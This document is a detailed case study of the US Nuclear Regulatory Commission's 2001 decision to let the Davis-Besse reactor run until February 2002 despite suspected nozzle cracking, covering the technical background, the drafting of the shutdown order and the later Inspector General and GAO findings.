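# The NRC's 2001 decision not to order the Davis-Besse reactor shut down

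## The reactor, the regulator and the sequence of events

The Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station is an 882-megawatt reactor on Lake Erie in Oak Harbor, Ohio, about 20 miles east of Toledo. In 2001 FirstEnergy owned it and ran it through a subsidiary, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. Its staff suspected cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and that November they finished an order that would have shut the plant by December 31. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, 2002, and the staff dropped the order. The inspection after the shutdown found cracked tubes and, beside one of them, a cavity where acid had eaten through the steel of the lid to a thin liner.

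The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report to Congress, called the damage to Davis-Besse's reactor vessel head the most serious safety issue for the American commercial nuclear industry since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC's Inspector General (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, had already faulted how the staff reached their decision. The staff could not determine whether Davis-Besse needed to shut down while it was running, because the tubes can be inspected thoroughly only when the reactor is off.

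### How the reactor keeps its water in

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor. Water flows past the uranium fuel, picks up heat and carries it to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbines. The reactor water leaves the core at about 605°F, and the plant keeps it under high pressure so that it does not boil. The vessel, its lid, the pipes and everything else that holds this water in form the reactor coolant pressure boundary. This boundary is the second of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world, after the metal tubing around the fuel and before the containment building. If water escapes through a break faster than the normal systems can replace it, the plant has a loss-of-coolant accident and depends on backup systems to keep the fuel from melting.

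The lid, or reactor vessel head, was a carbon steel cap 18 feet across and 6 inches thick that weighed 80 tons. Workers unbolted it at each refueling to reach the core. At Davis-Besse, 69 vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid. Most of them guided the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction, and the nozzles also had to hold back the reactor's water.

At Oconee, a sister plant in South Carolina, each nozzle in the reactor head was a tube about four inches across and five feet long. The builders chilled it to at least 140 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, slid it into its hole, where it expanded to a tight fit as it warmed, and then welded it to the underside of the head. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 2001-01* (2001), other pressurized water reactors had similar nozzles. The weld holds the tube in place and seals the hole. Below the weld, the end of the tube hangs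 in the reactor's water, so a crack there does not cause a leak. Above the weld, the wall of the tube is part of the pressure boundary.

The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction alongside the rods. Boric acid corrodes carbon steel, which lacks the chromium that gives stainless steel a protective film, so a thin stainless steel liner covers the inside of the head but not the outside. Leaks usually do little harm to the outside because the hot water flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode steel. Under some conditions, though, the water does not flash off and the acid stays liquid, and GAO noted that it can then damage carbon steel extensively and fast. The industry and the NRC had known of the danger for about three decades, and in 1988 the NRC wrote to owners to make sure they had programs to control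 it. White powder on a reactor head may be harmless residue from a leaky joint higher up, or it may come from a nozzle that is leaking through the head itself.

### Two kinds of crack

The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that cracks slowly in hot reactor water when it is under stress, and welding leaves considerable stress in the metal. Plants had been finding such cracks since the 1980s, nearly all of them axial, running along the length of the tube. An axial crack can leak, but the tube stays in one piece and the weld still holds it. A circumferential crack runs around the tube. If one above the weld goes all the way around and all the way through, the pressure inside the reactor can eject the severed nozzle and its control rod drive from the head, leaving an open hole in the pressure boundary.

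In 1993 the NRC staff concluded that nozzle cracking was not an immediate safety concern. They expected the cracks to be mostly axial, and they expected an axial crack to leak a substantial amount of water well before the nozzle failed. They thought inspectors walking the plant would see the leak before it did much damage to the head. The staff flagged circumferential cracks as a possible exception, to be handled plant by plant.

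Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors. At Oconee Unit 1 and Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1, the cracks were axial. The cracks at Arkansas were still a surprise, because the industry's model had placed that reactor more than 15 years of full-power operation behind the most susceptible plant.

Duke Energy found worse cracking at its Oconee Unit 3. On February 18, 2001, during a planned outage, it inspected the outside of the head and saw small deposits of boric acid, less than a cubic inch, around nine of the 69 nozzles. Such small deposits were visible largely because Duke had cleaned the head at the previous outage. Further tests found 47 indications of cracks in those nine nozzles, and Duke at first classed them all as either axial or harmlessly below the weld. Its workers discovered only during repairs that two nozzles had circumferential cracks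 above the weld, each running about 165 degrees, or nearly halfway, around the tube. One crack had gone all the way through the wall. Earlier ultrasonic scans had picked up signs of both cracks, but the people reading them had taken the marks for trivial surface cracking.

William Travers (2001), in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, the memorandum that carried the draft order for Davis-Besse, reported that one of the long cracks at Oconee had measured only 59 degrees on the scan. He also reported that the calculated leak from the nozzles was less than a gallon a year, far too little for a plant's leak detection systems to detect. Together, these findings removed most of the reassurance behind the 1993 judgment, because they showed that cracks could run around the tube with hardly any leak and that the usual tests could misjudge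 them. In April Duke found a much smaller circumferential crack at Oconee Unit 2, only 11 percent of the way through the wall.

Oconee Nuclear Station's *Licensee Event Report* on Unit 3 judged the event to be of "minimal safety significance", while the Inspector General recorded that both the NRC and the industry regarded a circumferential crack above the weld as a very significant concern. The plant's report also mentioned slight corrosion of the head, which a structural analysis had found harmless. That detail is notable in hindsight, but at the time attention was on the cracks, and on April 30 the NRC's *Information Notice 2001-05* (2001) alerted other owners to them.

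### Who could shut a reactor down

Five commissioners, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, head the NRC, and one of them serves as chairman. "The Commission" means these five, and "the staff" means everyone below them. In 2001 Travers led the staff as Executive Director for Operations. Samuel Collins, two levels below the commissioners, was Director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which was responsible for reactors. The Commission has the legal power to modify, suspend or revoke a license, but it had delegated the authority to sign such orders to Collins's post, so he could order a plant to shut down.

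Several technical divisions, the enforcement office and the agency's lawyers reviewed the Davis-Besse order before Collins sent it to Travers. Travers forwarded it to the commissioners "for information", without asking for a vote, and told them the staff would wait at least five working days before issuing it. He had handled the bulletin in much the same way that summer. The arrangement gave the commissioners time to object but left the decision with the staff. It also meant that a finished order could be with the commissioners before it took effect.

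An NRC bulletin asks many owners at once for information, and the agency prefers it to a "generic letter" when the matter is urgent. Bulletin 2001-01, issued on August 3, 2001, asked owners of the most susceptible plants either to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or to explain why they could safely wait. Unlike an order, it did not require inspections. Owners had to answer in writing, under oath, within 30 days, but they could decline to supply the information if they proposed another course and gave their reasons. The request still carried some pressure, since the rule that compels a reply exists to help the NRC decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a license.

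An order changes the license itself. Under section 2.202 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 2.202 Orders*), an order must allege either violations or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify it. The owner has 20 days to answer and may demand a hearing. The order can take effect immediately if public health or safety requires it, and a request for a hearing does not then suspend it. But the owner can ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

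The NRC very rarely orders a running plant to shut down. In 2004, GAO counted one such order in 28 years, issued to the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after the NRC found control room staff asleep on duty. The agency relies much more often on agreements with companies. After the cavity was discovered at Davis-Besse in March 2002, the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter listing six commitments the company had to meet before restarting the reactor. The reactor stayed shut for two years without a shutdown order.

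The NRC's test is whether it has *reasonable assurance of adequate protection* of public health and safety. The agency may act when it lacks that assurance, without having to show that a plant is dangerous. NRC guidance normally presumes that compliance with the regulations provides adequate protection, but the staff may set that presumption aside in a "special circumstance", such as a hazard that the regulations do not cover.

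GAO described the power more narrowly, as one the NRC can use if a plant is not complying with its license *and* poses an undue risk. The Inspector General read it as covering any case where reasonable assurance is missing. Section 2.202 fits the Inspector General's reading better because it allows an order for either a violation or a potentially hazardous condition. It does not specify how much evidence of such a condition is enough, and in November 2001 the staff had no written guidance specifically for shutdown decisions.

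### Chronology

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* dates the discovery of the cavity to March 5, 2002, while GAO dates it to March 7. The later entries below come mainly from the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), and the date of the agency's internal review comes from its *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page.

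| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 18, 2001 | Duke Energy finds boric acid around nine nozzles at Oconee Unit 3; repairs later expose two long circumferential cracks | Travers |
| April 2001 | Duke finds a circumferential crack at Oconee Unit 2 | NRC |
| April 30, 2001 | NRC alerts owners to the Oconee cracks | NRC |
| August 3, 2001 | NRC issues Bulletin 2001-01 | NRC |
| September 4, 2001 | FirstEnergy replies that it will inspect at its next refueling, due to start on March 30, 2002 | Inspector General |
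| October 2001 | Staff begin drafting shutdown orders for Davis-Besse and for D.C. Cook Unit 2 | Inspector General |
| November 16, 2001 | Collins sends a draft order for Davis-Besse to Travers | Inspector General |
| November 21, 2001 | Travers sends the finished order to the commissioners; the staff have dropped the one for Cook | Travers |
| About November 27, 2001 | A senior NRC manager tells FirstEnergy about the order; the company sends a list of steps it would take to avoid it | Inspector General |
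| November 28, 2001 | FirstEnergy commits at a public meeting to shut down by February 16; the staff meet and vote | Inspector General |
| November 29, 2001 | Collins decides to let the plant run until February 16 | Inspector General |
| December 4, 2001 | NRC accepts the company's proposal by letter | Inspector General |
| February 16, 2002 | Davis-Besse shuts down | NRC |
| March 5 or 7, 2002 | Workers discover the cavity in the vessel head | NRC, GAO |
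| March 12, 2002 | NRC starts a special inspection | NRC |
| March 13, 2002 | NRC issues the confirmatory action letter | NRC |
| April 29, 2002 | NRC charters an oversight panel for the plant | NRC |
| August 16, 2002 | The panel issues a checklist for restart | NRC |
| September 30, 2002 | An NRC task force reports, with 51 recommendations | NRC |
| December 2, 2002 | NRC sends FirstEnergy its written reasons for the November 2001 decision | Inspector General |
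| December 30, 2002 | The Inspector General reports on the decision | Inspector General |
| March 8, 2004 | NRC approves the restart and orders five years of independent assessments | NRC |

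## Setting the inspection deadline

In the summer of 2001 the staff had a rough method for deciding which reactors to inspect first, but they chose a deadline without a method for deciding how soon the inspections were needed.

### Sorting the reactors

The method came from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies. In May 2001 it sent the NRC a ranking of the 69 operating pressurized water reactors by how far each was from the condition of Oconee Unit 3 when Duke found the long circumferential cracks there. The institute's engineers measured this in effective full-power years, each equal to one year of running at 100 percent power. Alloy 600 cracks faster when it is hotter, so they adjusted each plant's running time for the temperature of its vessel head. A reactor ranked at three years would match Oconee 3 after about three more years of full-power running.

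In Bulletin 2001-01, the staff used this ranking to divide the reactors into four groups and suggested an inspection for each group. The Inspector General later reported how many plants were in each of the top two groups.

| Group | Distance from Oconee 3 | Reactors | Suggested inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks or leaks already found | Not applicable | 5 | Scan through the metal of every nozzle, by a method able to find cracks that start on the outside |
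| High susceptibility | Under 5 years | 7 | "Qualified" visual examination of every nozzle |
| Moderate susceptibility | 5 to 30 years | 57, together with the low group | "Effective" visual examination of every nozzle |
| Low susceptibility | Over 30 years | See above | Nothing beyond existing requirements |

Both kinds of visual examination meant looking for boric acid on top of the head, with no insulation or old deposits in the way. For a *qualified* examination, the owner also had to show that any nozzle cracked through its wall would leak enough water to leave a visible deposit. This was hard to show because at 43 plants the specified fit between nozzle and hole was tighter than at Oconee, so a cracked nozzle might leave no visible deposit.

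The staff wrote in the bulletin that the ranking had "large uncertainties and no predictive capability" and was only a place to start. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2001), a panel of outside experts that advises the Commission, gave some of the reasons in *Circumferential Cracking of PWR Vessel Head Penetrations*. It pointed out that the ranking was based only on temperature and running time, and left out the stresses locked into the metal, the composition and heat treatment of the alloy, welding practice and the local chemistry. In the fall, one plant from the moderate group reported a circumferential crack.

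The boundary of the high-susceptibility group was also a judgment. On July 19, Jon Johnson sent an internal review committee a draft bulletin that set it at four years (*Request for Review and Endorsement of the Proposed Bulletin*, 2001). The bulletin published two weeks later set it at five. FirstEnergy complained in October that the industry had set its own boundary at three years and that Davis-Besse had been at 3.1 years in March. The complaint was weak, because the reactor's margin had shrunk since March and it fell within both the four-year and five-year boundaries.

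### Why December 31

The bulletin mentions the date only in a question. The staff asked owners in the top two groups who did not plan to inspect before December 31, 2001 to explain why they concluded that they would keep meeting the regulations until they inspected. For the moderate group, the same question referred to the next scheduled refueling outage instead of a calendar date.

Johnson's July draft already included the December 31 date. The papers he sent with it set the same day for the staff's first assessment of the owners' answers, with any new rules to follow in early 2002. The staff wanted to know by that date how widespread the cracking was, which fits what a senior manager later told the Inspector General, that "we needed to know by the end of the year".

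Other staff members gave the Inspector General more practical reasons. They said five months would let some owners inspect during outages they had already scheduled and give the rest time to plan an extra one. If all 12 of the most susceptible plants tried to inspect at once, there would not be enough qualified people or test equipment. One engineer thought the whole country had only two sets of equipment for the required examination. The staff also wanted to spare owners undue expense. An engineer said there was "no magical technical basis" for the date and that any other would have been just as relevant. The senior manager admitted some unease about setting an arbitrary date but thought it almost impossible to avoid.

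Collins gave a similar account in the draft order, writing that the staff chose December 31 because they needed more information in good time and owners needed time to plan, inspect and make repairs. He did not connect the date to the size a crack might have reached by then.

The staff could hardly have set a better deadline in August. In July the advisory committee had told the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, that risk would be the best measure of urgency, but that the agency could not yet predict cracking or assess its risk well enough to provide "defensible bases for decisions on the urgency" of inspections. The committee still wanted the most susceptible reactors to have priority in 2001. A round date that matched the supply of crews was sensible for a request for information. It became a problem when the staff put it in a shutdown order, which needed a different kind of justification.

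### Immediately, or at the end of the year

By October the staff were drafting orders for owners who would not inspect in time. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), by Paul Gunter and David Lochbaum, reconstructs the next steps from internal NRC records. Both were critics of the agency. Gunter worked for the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, and Lochbaum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose complaint led to the Inspector General's inquiry. By their account, two managers, Brian Sheron and Jack Strosnider, decided on October 31 that the orders should require a shutdown by December 31 rather than immediately. They acted on direction from a third manager, Bill Kane. The draft order for Davis-Besse would have taken legal effect when issued but gave the company until the end of the year to comply.

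Gunter and Lochbaum call this the fundamental mistake of the affair. The managers thought they could justify an immediate shutdown. On November 15 Sheron wrote to a commissioner's assistant that the staff could have argued for one but were "exercising discretion" in letting the plants run until December 31, and not beyond. The next day another manager, John Zwolinski, reported that someone from Travers's office had questioned the date. Zwolinski had answered that the staff could justify shutting the plants down that day, but that "it would clearly be punitive to immediately shut a plant down" and have it sit for a month waiting for inspection equipment.

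Zwolinski argued as if the only purpose of a shutdown was to allow an inspection, which would make an idle month a waste. But the staff worried that pressure inside a running reactor would eject a cracked nozzle. That cannot happen in a cold, depressurized reactor, whether or not an inspector has arrived. The idle month would therefore have made the plant somewhat safer, and the managers judged that this did not justify the shutdown. They may have been right for a delay of a few weeks, but they were deciding how much risk to accept, and they explained the decision as a matter of fairness.

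### What the other owners did

By November 1, 10 of the 12 plants in the top two groups had either inspected their nozzles satisfactorily or decided to shut down and inspect them before the deadline.

Some owners had needed pressure from the NRC. On September 28 Sheron telephoned the owners of four reactors, H.B. Robinson, Davis-Besse, Surry Unit 2 and North Anna Unit 2, to tell them he was concerned about the timing and scope of their inspections. In mid-October the staff's list of unacceptable replies named Surry 2, North Anna 2, Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook Unit 2. By October 18 Dominion, which owned Surry and North Anna, had volunteered to shut down North Anna 2 before the end of the year, and on November 2 it told the NRC it would do the same at Surry 2. Gunter and Lochbaum think the threat of an order moved Dominion and that FirstEnergy treated the same threat as a bluff. The timing is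 consistent with that, but Dominion had also found cracks that fall at North Anna 1 and Surry 1, so it had its own reason to inspect the sister units.

D.C. Cook Unit 2, in Michigan, is the more useful comparison because it got an extension. Its owner, Indiana Michigan Power, asked to run the reactor until a refueling outage due to begin on January 19, 2002. The company justified the request in *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2001) and gave the staff detailed data from past inspections of the head. Collins proposed an order for Cook on November 16 but had dropped it by November 21 because he accepted the company's justification for the delay.

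According to the Inspector General, the staff gave Cook credit for time it had spent shut down earlier in the year. This has some logic, since the cracks grow when the metal is hot and under stress. On this reading, the deadline was a limit on running time, and a plant that had been off for some weeks could reach that limit some weeks later. Cook asked for 19 days past the deadline, while FirstEnergy at first asked for about three months. FirstEnergy's case rested largely on its own past inspections, which the staff did not accept. Cook also had a different design from Davis-Besse, and inspectors had found cracks at all six of the other reactors that shared Davis-Besse's design.

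After granting the exception, however, the staff could no longer present December 31 as a deadline that every highly susceptible plant had to meet.

### Why January 5?

FirstEnergy began questioning the date on October 1, in an email to the NRC's project manager for the plant. Ten days later, FirstEnergy's managers told the commissioners' technical assistants that the NRC had to provide the basis for its conclusions. Travers's office questioned the date in mid-November, and after November 21 the assistants could examine the draft order.

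Several assistants told the Inspector General that the staff did not make a strong case for a shutdown on December 31. The staff could not explain to them why Davis-Besse was presumably safe to run until that date but unsafe the day after. One assistant complained that the NRC had never shown why January 5 was any more dangerous.

Taken literally, the question would count against any deadline, because a slowly growing risk does not change sharply from one day to the next. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is still reasonable even though driving at 56 is about as safe. The staff could have replied that the time until December 31 was a grace period. In the draft order, Collins had written that he lacked reasonable assurance of adequate protection without timely inspections, and that finding did not depend on a particular date.

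That reply raises the harder question of why the reactor should run for even one more day if the assurance was missing. The staff's answer, given in Zwolinski's email, was that an immediate shutdown would be unfair while equipment was scarce. Once they had accepted that reason for waiting until December 31, they had no principle that ruled out waiting until February. The inspection results weakened their position further. By mid-November six of the 12 plants had reported, and four had found small circumferential cracks, none of which the NRC considered an immediate danger.

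The burden of proof had also shifted to the NRC staff. In August they had asked owners to justify running past December 31, but by late November they were trying to show that it would be unsafe for Davis-Besse to do so.

In the second finding of the 2002 report, the Inspector General concluded that the date had no scientific basis and that the staff had tried unsuccessfully to defend it, even though Collins had stated that the NRC could not assure adequate protection without the inspections. Elsewhere in the report, the Inspector General wrote that the staff's preoccupation with the date had overshadowed Collins's determination.

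The Commission rejected the finding as "misleading". Meserve replied for all five commissioners in a letter of January 8, 2003, which the agency released with a *Notice to Editors* (2003). He objected that the Inspector General had treated December 31 as "an inflexible deadline", when the bulletin expressly let owners justify a later date. He argued that Davis-Besse would be inspected by order or by agreement, so only the timing was unsettled, and it was unfair to criticize the staff for addressing it. The company had given a justification, he wrote, and the expert staff had agreed that no significant safety concern ruled out running the reactor until February 16.

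Meserve was right about the bulletin, which mentions December 31 only in a question inviting owners to explain a later date. But the assistants had been questioning the order's deadline, not the bulletin's. In the order, Collins had written that running a highly susceptible plant past December 31 without an acceptable inspection was "unacceptable". That was a much firmer position than the bulletin's, though the staff had no better reason for the date than they had in August.

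### What a defensible deadline would have rested on

The bulletin contains the principle that the staff needed. Cracks should grow slowly enough, they wrote, that a nozzle found sound at one inspection does not reach a critical size before the next. Turned into a deadline, this becomes a short calculation:

time allowed = (largest acceptable crack − assumed crack now) ÷ growth rate

The staff had some of the numbers for setting a deadline by late 2001. NRC engineer Allen Hiser used a critical crack size of 270 degrees around the nozzle in a preliminary assessment recorded in an NRC meeting summary. In a November 26 email that Gunter and Lochbaum quote, he estimated that running Davis-Besse 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler would slow crack growth by about 0.8 degrees of arc a month. FirstEnergy estimated the same reduction at 16 percent, so the two figures imply growth of roughly 5 degrees of arc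 a month at the normal temperature.

If Davis-Besse had a crack as long as the ones at Oconee 3, about 165 degrees, it would have 105 degrees left to grow before reaching the critical size, which would take 21 months. A crack that already covered 240 degrees would get there in six months. The result depends almost entirely on the starting size, and nobody had measured a crack at Davis-Besse. The growth rate was also uncertain. The advisory committee had warned that no suitable data existed for these cracks, because nobody knew the chemistry of the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head, where they start.

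This is why the calculation needs a margin, with the acceptable crack size set well below the critical size. According to slides from the NRC's Office of Research, an expert group had confirmed that Alloy 600 nozzles could tolerate very large circumferential cracks. But those margin calculations did not consider crack growth, so they did not show how long a cracked nozzle would hold.

The answer to the assistants' question, under these assumptions, is that a crack would grow a little under one degree between December 31 and January 5. The staff could then have defended a starting crack size and a margin instead of a date, and FirstEnergy would have had to dispute those. The calculation might well have favored the company, because on the Oconee assumption it allows a good deal more time than the staff did.

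## Drafting the shutdown order and deciding how much proof it needed

The staff intended to put a crack growth rate in the order. Burkhart (2001), in *Meeting to Discuss Orders*, circulated a version on November 1 with a placeholder for the agency's materials engineers to fill in. But the order that went to the commissioners three weeks later contains no growth rate and no estimate of how big a crack at Davis-Besse might be. Collins relied instead on what inspectors had found at similar reactors and on how little of its own reactor FirstEnergy had been able to see.

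### Two months of drafts

The staff started work on the order within a week of FirstEnergy's first reply. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002), an index of records released under the Freedom of Information Act, lists a September 10 white paper on the policy for issuing orders and a September 20 paper on the bases for them. It lists full drafts from mid-October on. This probably explains why the Inspector General dated the drafting to October, while Gunter, in NIRS's *Commission Response of June 09, 2003* (2003), a letter to the NRC's next chairman, dated it to September.

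An internal NRC e-mail from October lists two complaints about an early draft of the order from "Brian", evidently Sheron. He wanted a better reason for the December 31 date, and he thought the drafters had neglected half of the legal test. In the staff's analysis, the NRC has reasonable assurance of adequate protection if a reactor complies with the regulations and poses no undue risk, and the draft addressed only compliance.

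Burkhart's version of November 1 would have taken effect only on December 31. It also included an admission, in capitals, that the date had no technical basis and that the drafters still had to reconcile continued operation with the "adequate protection issue". By November 5 the order's title again included "effective immediately", and the final version kept the phrase. With that wording, FirstEnergy could not have used a hearing request to keep running until its March outage.

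The agency's lawyers and engineers worked on the text together. Burkhart reported in an NRC e-mail of November 6 that he and the lawyers had gone through about three revisions that day.

### The evidence

In the order that Travers forwarded, Collins first used the cracks at Oconee to show that the existing inspection rules did not work. Federal regulations required owners to follow the inspection code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which called for a visual check of the reactor head at each refueling. The code let the inspector leave the insulation in place, set no standard for how clean the head had to be, and did not require scanning the nozzles for cracks. A leaking nozzle might leave only a few grams of boric acid, so an owner could pass every required inspection with a leak in the head. This was the "special circumstance" that allowed the staff to set aside their usual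 presumption that compliance with the rules is enough.

Collins then listed what owners had found since August. Nine nozzles were cracked at North Anna Unit 1, seven at Three Mile Island Unit 1 and ten at Surry Unit 1. Crystal River Unit 3 had circumferential cracking, and Duke had found another nozzle with a circumferential crack at Oconee 3. He conceded that none of these inspections had found a nozzle about to fail, but argued that plants varied so much that others might be in worse condition.

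Two counts of reactors linked these findings to Davis-Besse. The first covered 13 reactors that either ranked as highly susceptible or already had known leaks or cracks. Recent nozzle inspections at ten of them had found cracks at nine. Collins wrote that two others would be inspected before December 31, which seems to overlook the extension he had just given D.C. Cook. The second count covered the seven reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox, including Davis-Besse. Inspections had found cracked and leaking nozzles at all six of the others, and circumferential cracks at three.

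FirstEnergy answered that it had looked at the head with a remote camera at each of its last three refuelings. Collins stated how many of the 69 nozzles the company had seen.

| Refueling outage | Nozzles examined | Nozzles not examined | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1996 | 65 | 4 | 94% |
| Spring 1998 | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| Spring 2000 | 45 | 24 | 65% |

By his count, nobody had examined 24 of the nozzles since 1998 or 19 of them since 1996, and nobody had ever examined four. FirstEnergy said it had missed nozzles in the later outages because boric acid that had leaked from other places, such as flanges above the head, had hidden them. It could not show that the four nozzles it had never examined had a gap through which a leak would reach the surface.

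The staff also gave little weight to the results for nozzles that FirstEnergy had examined. Collins wrote that poor lighting and camera angles could have kept inspectors from noticing the tiny deposits a cracked nozzle leaves, so the inspections "may provide little or no insight" into the condition of the welds. He relied on the company's description of its inspections, and parts of that description later proved misleading.

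He concluded that it was "reasonable to expect" that Davis-Besse could have significant cracking, and "highly probable" that the reactor was then leaking through its pressure boundary, in violation of its license.

### The legal ground and the three requirements

Collins had just written that a violation was highly probable, but he based the order on another ground that section 2.202 allows, a potentially hazardous condition. In the part of the order on Davis-Besse he found that such a condition "exists", but in the part that would have changed the license he wrote that it "may exist". The weaker claim was easier to defend, and it was arguably all the regulation required, since a condition can be potentially hazardous before anyone has shown that it will do harm.

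The staff borrowed a procedure from their guidance on license amendments to get from a potential hazard to a lack of reasonable assurance. Burkhart's draft describes three steps. The staff first identify a risk that the regulations do not address. They then test it against five safety principles, and Collins found that Davis-Besse failed four of them. Finally, they ask what would provide adequate protection. Here Collins used the NRC's General Design Criteria, its basic requirements for reactor design. Criterion 14 requires a pressure boundary with "an extremely low probability of abnormal leakage", but on Collins's evidence a leak at Davis-Besse was more likely than not.

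The finding about adequate protection also meant the staff did not have to analyze whether the order was worth its cost. The NRC's backfit rule normally makes the staff do that analysis for new requirements on existing plants, but Burkhart's draft invoked an exception for measures needed to assure adequate protection.

The order itself had three requirements:

1. FirstEnergy had to shut the reactor down no later than December 31 and bring it promptly to cold shutdown.
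2. Before restarting, it had to show that the nozzles were free of significant defects. This meant a qualified visual examination of every nozzle or, failing that, a surface examination or a scan through the metal of every nozzle.
3. It could not restart until the staff had found both the scope and the results of the examination acceptable.

FirstEnergy could not have satisfied the order with more analysis alone, because the second requirement called for an inspection. But Collins could have relaxed or rescinded any of the terms if the company had shown good cause. So issuing the order would not have committed the staff to a December 31 shutdown if FirstEnergy had produced better evidence that month.

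The Inspector General calculated that the staff could not have issued the order before November 29. FirstEnergy would then have had 20 days, until at least December 19, to answer and ask for a hearing. Anyone else adversely affected by the order would have had the same right. To have the order's immediate effect lifted in the meantime, FirstEnergy would have had to show that the order lacked "adequate evidence". The regulation does not require the staff to have proof or certainty at that stage.

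### What six out of six implies

A short calculation gives some sense of how strong the evidence was. It is the author's illustration, not the staff's. Let p be the unknown share of reactors like Davis-Besse that have a leaking nozzle, and suppose that before anyone inspected, every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. If s of the n reactors inspected so far have leaks, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next one leaks:

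probability = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With six leaks in six inspections, the rule puts the probability of a leak at 7/8, or 87.5 percent. In effect, it adds two imaginary reactors to the record, one leaking and one sound, so a short run of identical results does not produce certainty.

The calculation assumes that nothing known in advance set Davis-Besse apart from the other six, which was fair in November 2001. The reactor had the same designer and nozzle alloy, its age and temperature put it in the high-susceptibility group, and FirstEnergy had tried for two months without success to persuade the staff that Davis-Besse was different. If the company had shown, for example, that its nozzles came from a more resistant batch of metal, the 7/8 figure would no longer have applied.

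It also treats the six results as separate pieces of evidence. Three of them come from Oconee, where one company ran all three units. Counting Oconee as a single case leaves four leaks in four inspections, and the rule then gives 5/6, or 83 percent.

The starting assumption matters more. Someone who thought such leaks were rare might start as if they had already seen one leaking reactor and nine sound ones, which gives a probability of 10 percent. Six leaks in six inspections would still raise that estimate to 7/16, or about 44 percent, which few regulators would call extremely low.

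The order's count of nine cracked reactors out of ten adds less evidence than it seems to, because the nine include the six sister plants. Outside the Babcock & Wilcox family, three of the four reactors counted had cracks.

Circumferential cracks had turned up at three of the six sister plants, so the same rule gives a probability of 1/2 for Davis-Besse. No sister plant had a nozzle about to break off. The rule gives a probability of 1/8 for that, but this figure comes entirely from the imaginary bad reactor. The record at other plants made a leak likely, but it did not show whether a nozzle was close to ejection, which was the accident the staff were trying to prevent.

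At the public meeting on November 28, FirstEnergy presented its own estimate that one to nine nozzles were leaking, depending on the method. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, Guy Campbell, a FirstEnergy vice president, had conceded to the staff that at least one nozzle was cracked and leaking. By the end of November, the staff and the company largely agreed that Davis-Besse probably had a leak, but they had not settled whether a probable leak was enough to act on.

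### The Catch-22

Davis-Besse's license did not allow any leak through the pressure boundary. If the operators identified one, they had to shut the plant down completely within 30 hours. But the 30 hours started only when someone identified a leak, and a leaking nozzle could release less than a gallon a year.

Steven Long, a senior risk analyst on the staff, wanted to issue the order. In a memorandum to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he wrote that management presumed a plant was complying with the leakage limit until someone found a leak there. He thought this presumption was right for citing a plant for a violation. Every reactor loses some water in ways its license permits, and measurements of that loss are too uncertain to show whether a little more is escaping through the pressure boundary.

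Many of the staff whom the Inspector General interviewed were unwilling to take any enforcement action without absolute proof of a violation. One engineer went through the results from the six sister plants and agreed that, logically, the seventh, Davis-Besse, would have cracks. Collins told the investigators that it was legally difficult to write an order without knowing for certain that there were cracks. Another senior official found it hard to base an argument on what the agency did not know. He said the staff were in essence asking owners to explain why they did *not* have the problem.

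GAO called the NRC's situation a Catch-22 because the agency needed irrefutable proof to order a shutdown but could not get that proof without shutting the plant down. GAO also reported the Union of Concerned Scientists' view that an agency with such a standard would probably never order a shutdown.

GAO's count of one shutdown order in 28 years seems to support this, as does the order itself, since at Peach Bottom the NRC did not have to infer a violation from what had happened at other plants. But the count is weaker evidence than it looks, because owners often shut down under pressure before an order becomes necessary, as Dominion did that fall. More tellingly, GAO found that the NRC had no guidance or standards on the quality of evidence needed to conclude that a plant may pose an undue risk, so the staff had to invent a standard while negotiating with FirstEnergy.

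The Inspector General's third finding was that the NRC "appears to have informally established" an unreasonably high burden, absolute proof of a safety problem, when the legal question was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance. According to the finding, the staff had cited this standard as a reason for letting Davis-Besse run until February 16, despite strong signs that the plant was violating its license.

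The commissioners rejected the Inspector General's finding in the NRC's point-by-point reply of January 2003. They wrote that an order to maintain reasonable assurance does not require absolute proof, and that the Inspector General may have been confused about the basis for this order. They agreed that the staff could not have based an order on a license violation without known leakage, but said the staff had never planned to. They added that possible cracking did not make the reactor unsafe for a short period. The staff had allowed for cracks, concluded that an accident before February 16 was acceptably unlikely, and turned out to be right about the nozzles.

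The text of the order supports the commissioners on the first point. Collins based it on a potentially hazardous condition, which did not require a confirmed leak, and cited the probable violation only as part of the evidence. Staff who believed they needed absolute proof could not have written it. But the commissioners' reply did not explain why so many of the staff, including Collins, told investigators that they did need it. The commissioners also conceded that the Catch-22 applied to the rule about leaks, the strictest and clearest rule that Davis-Besse was probably breaking.

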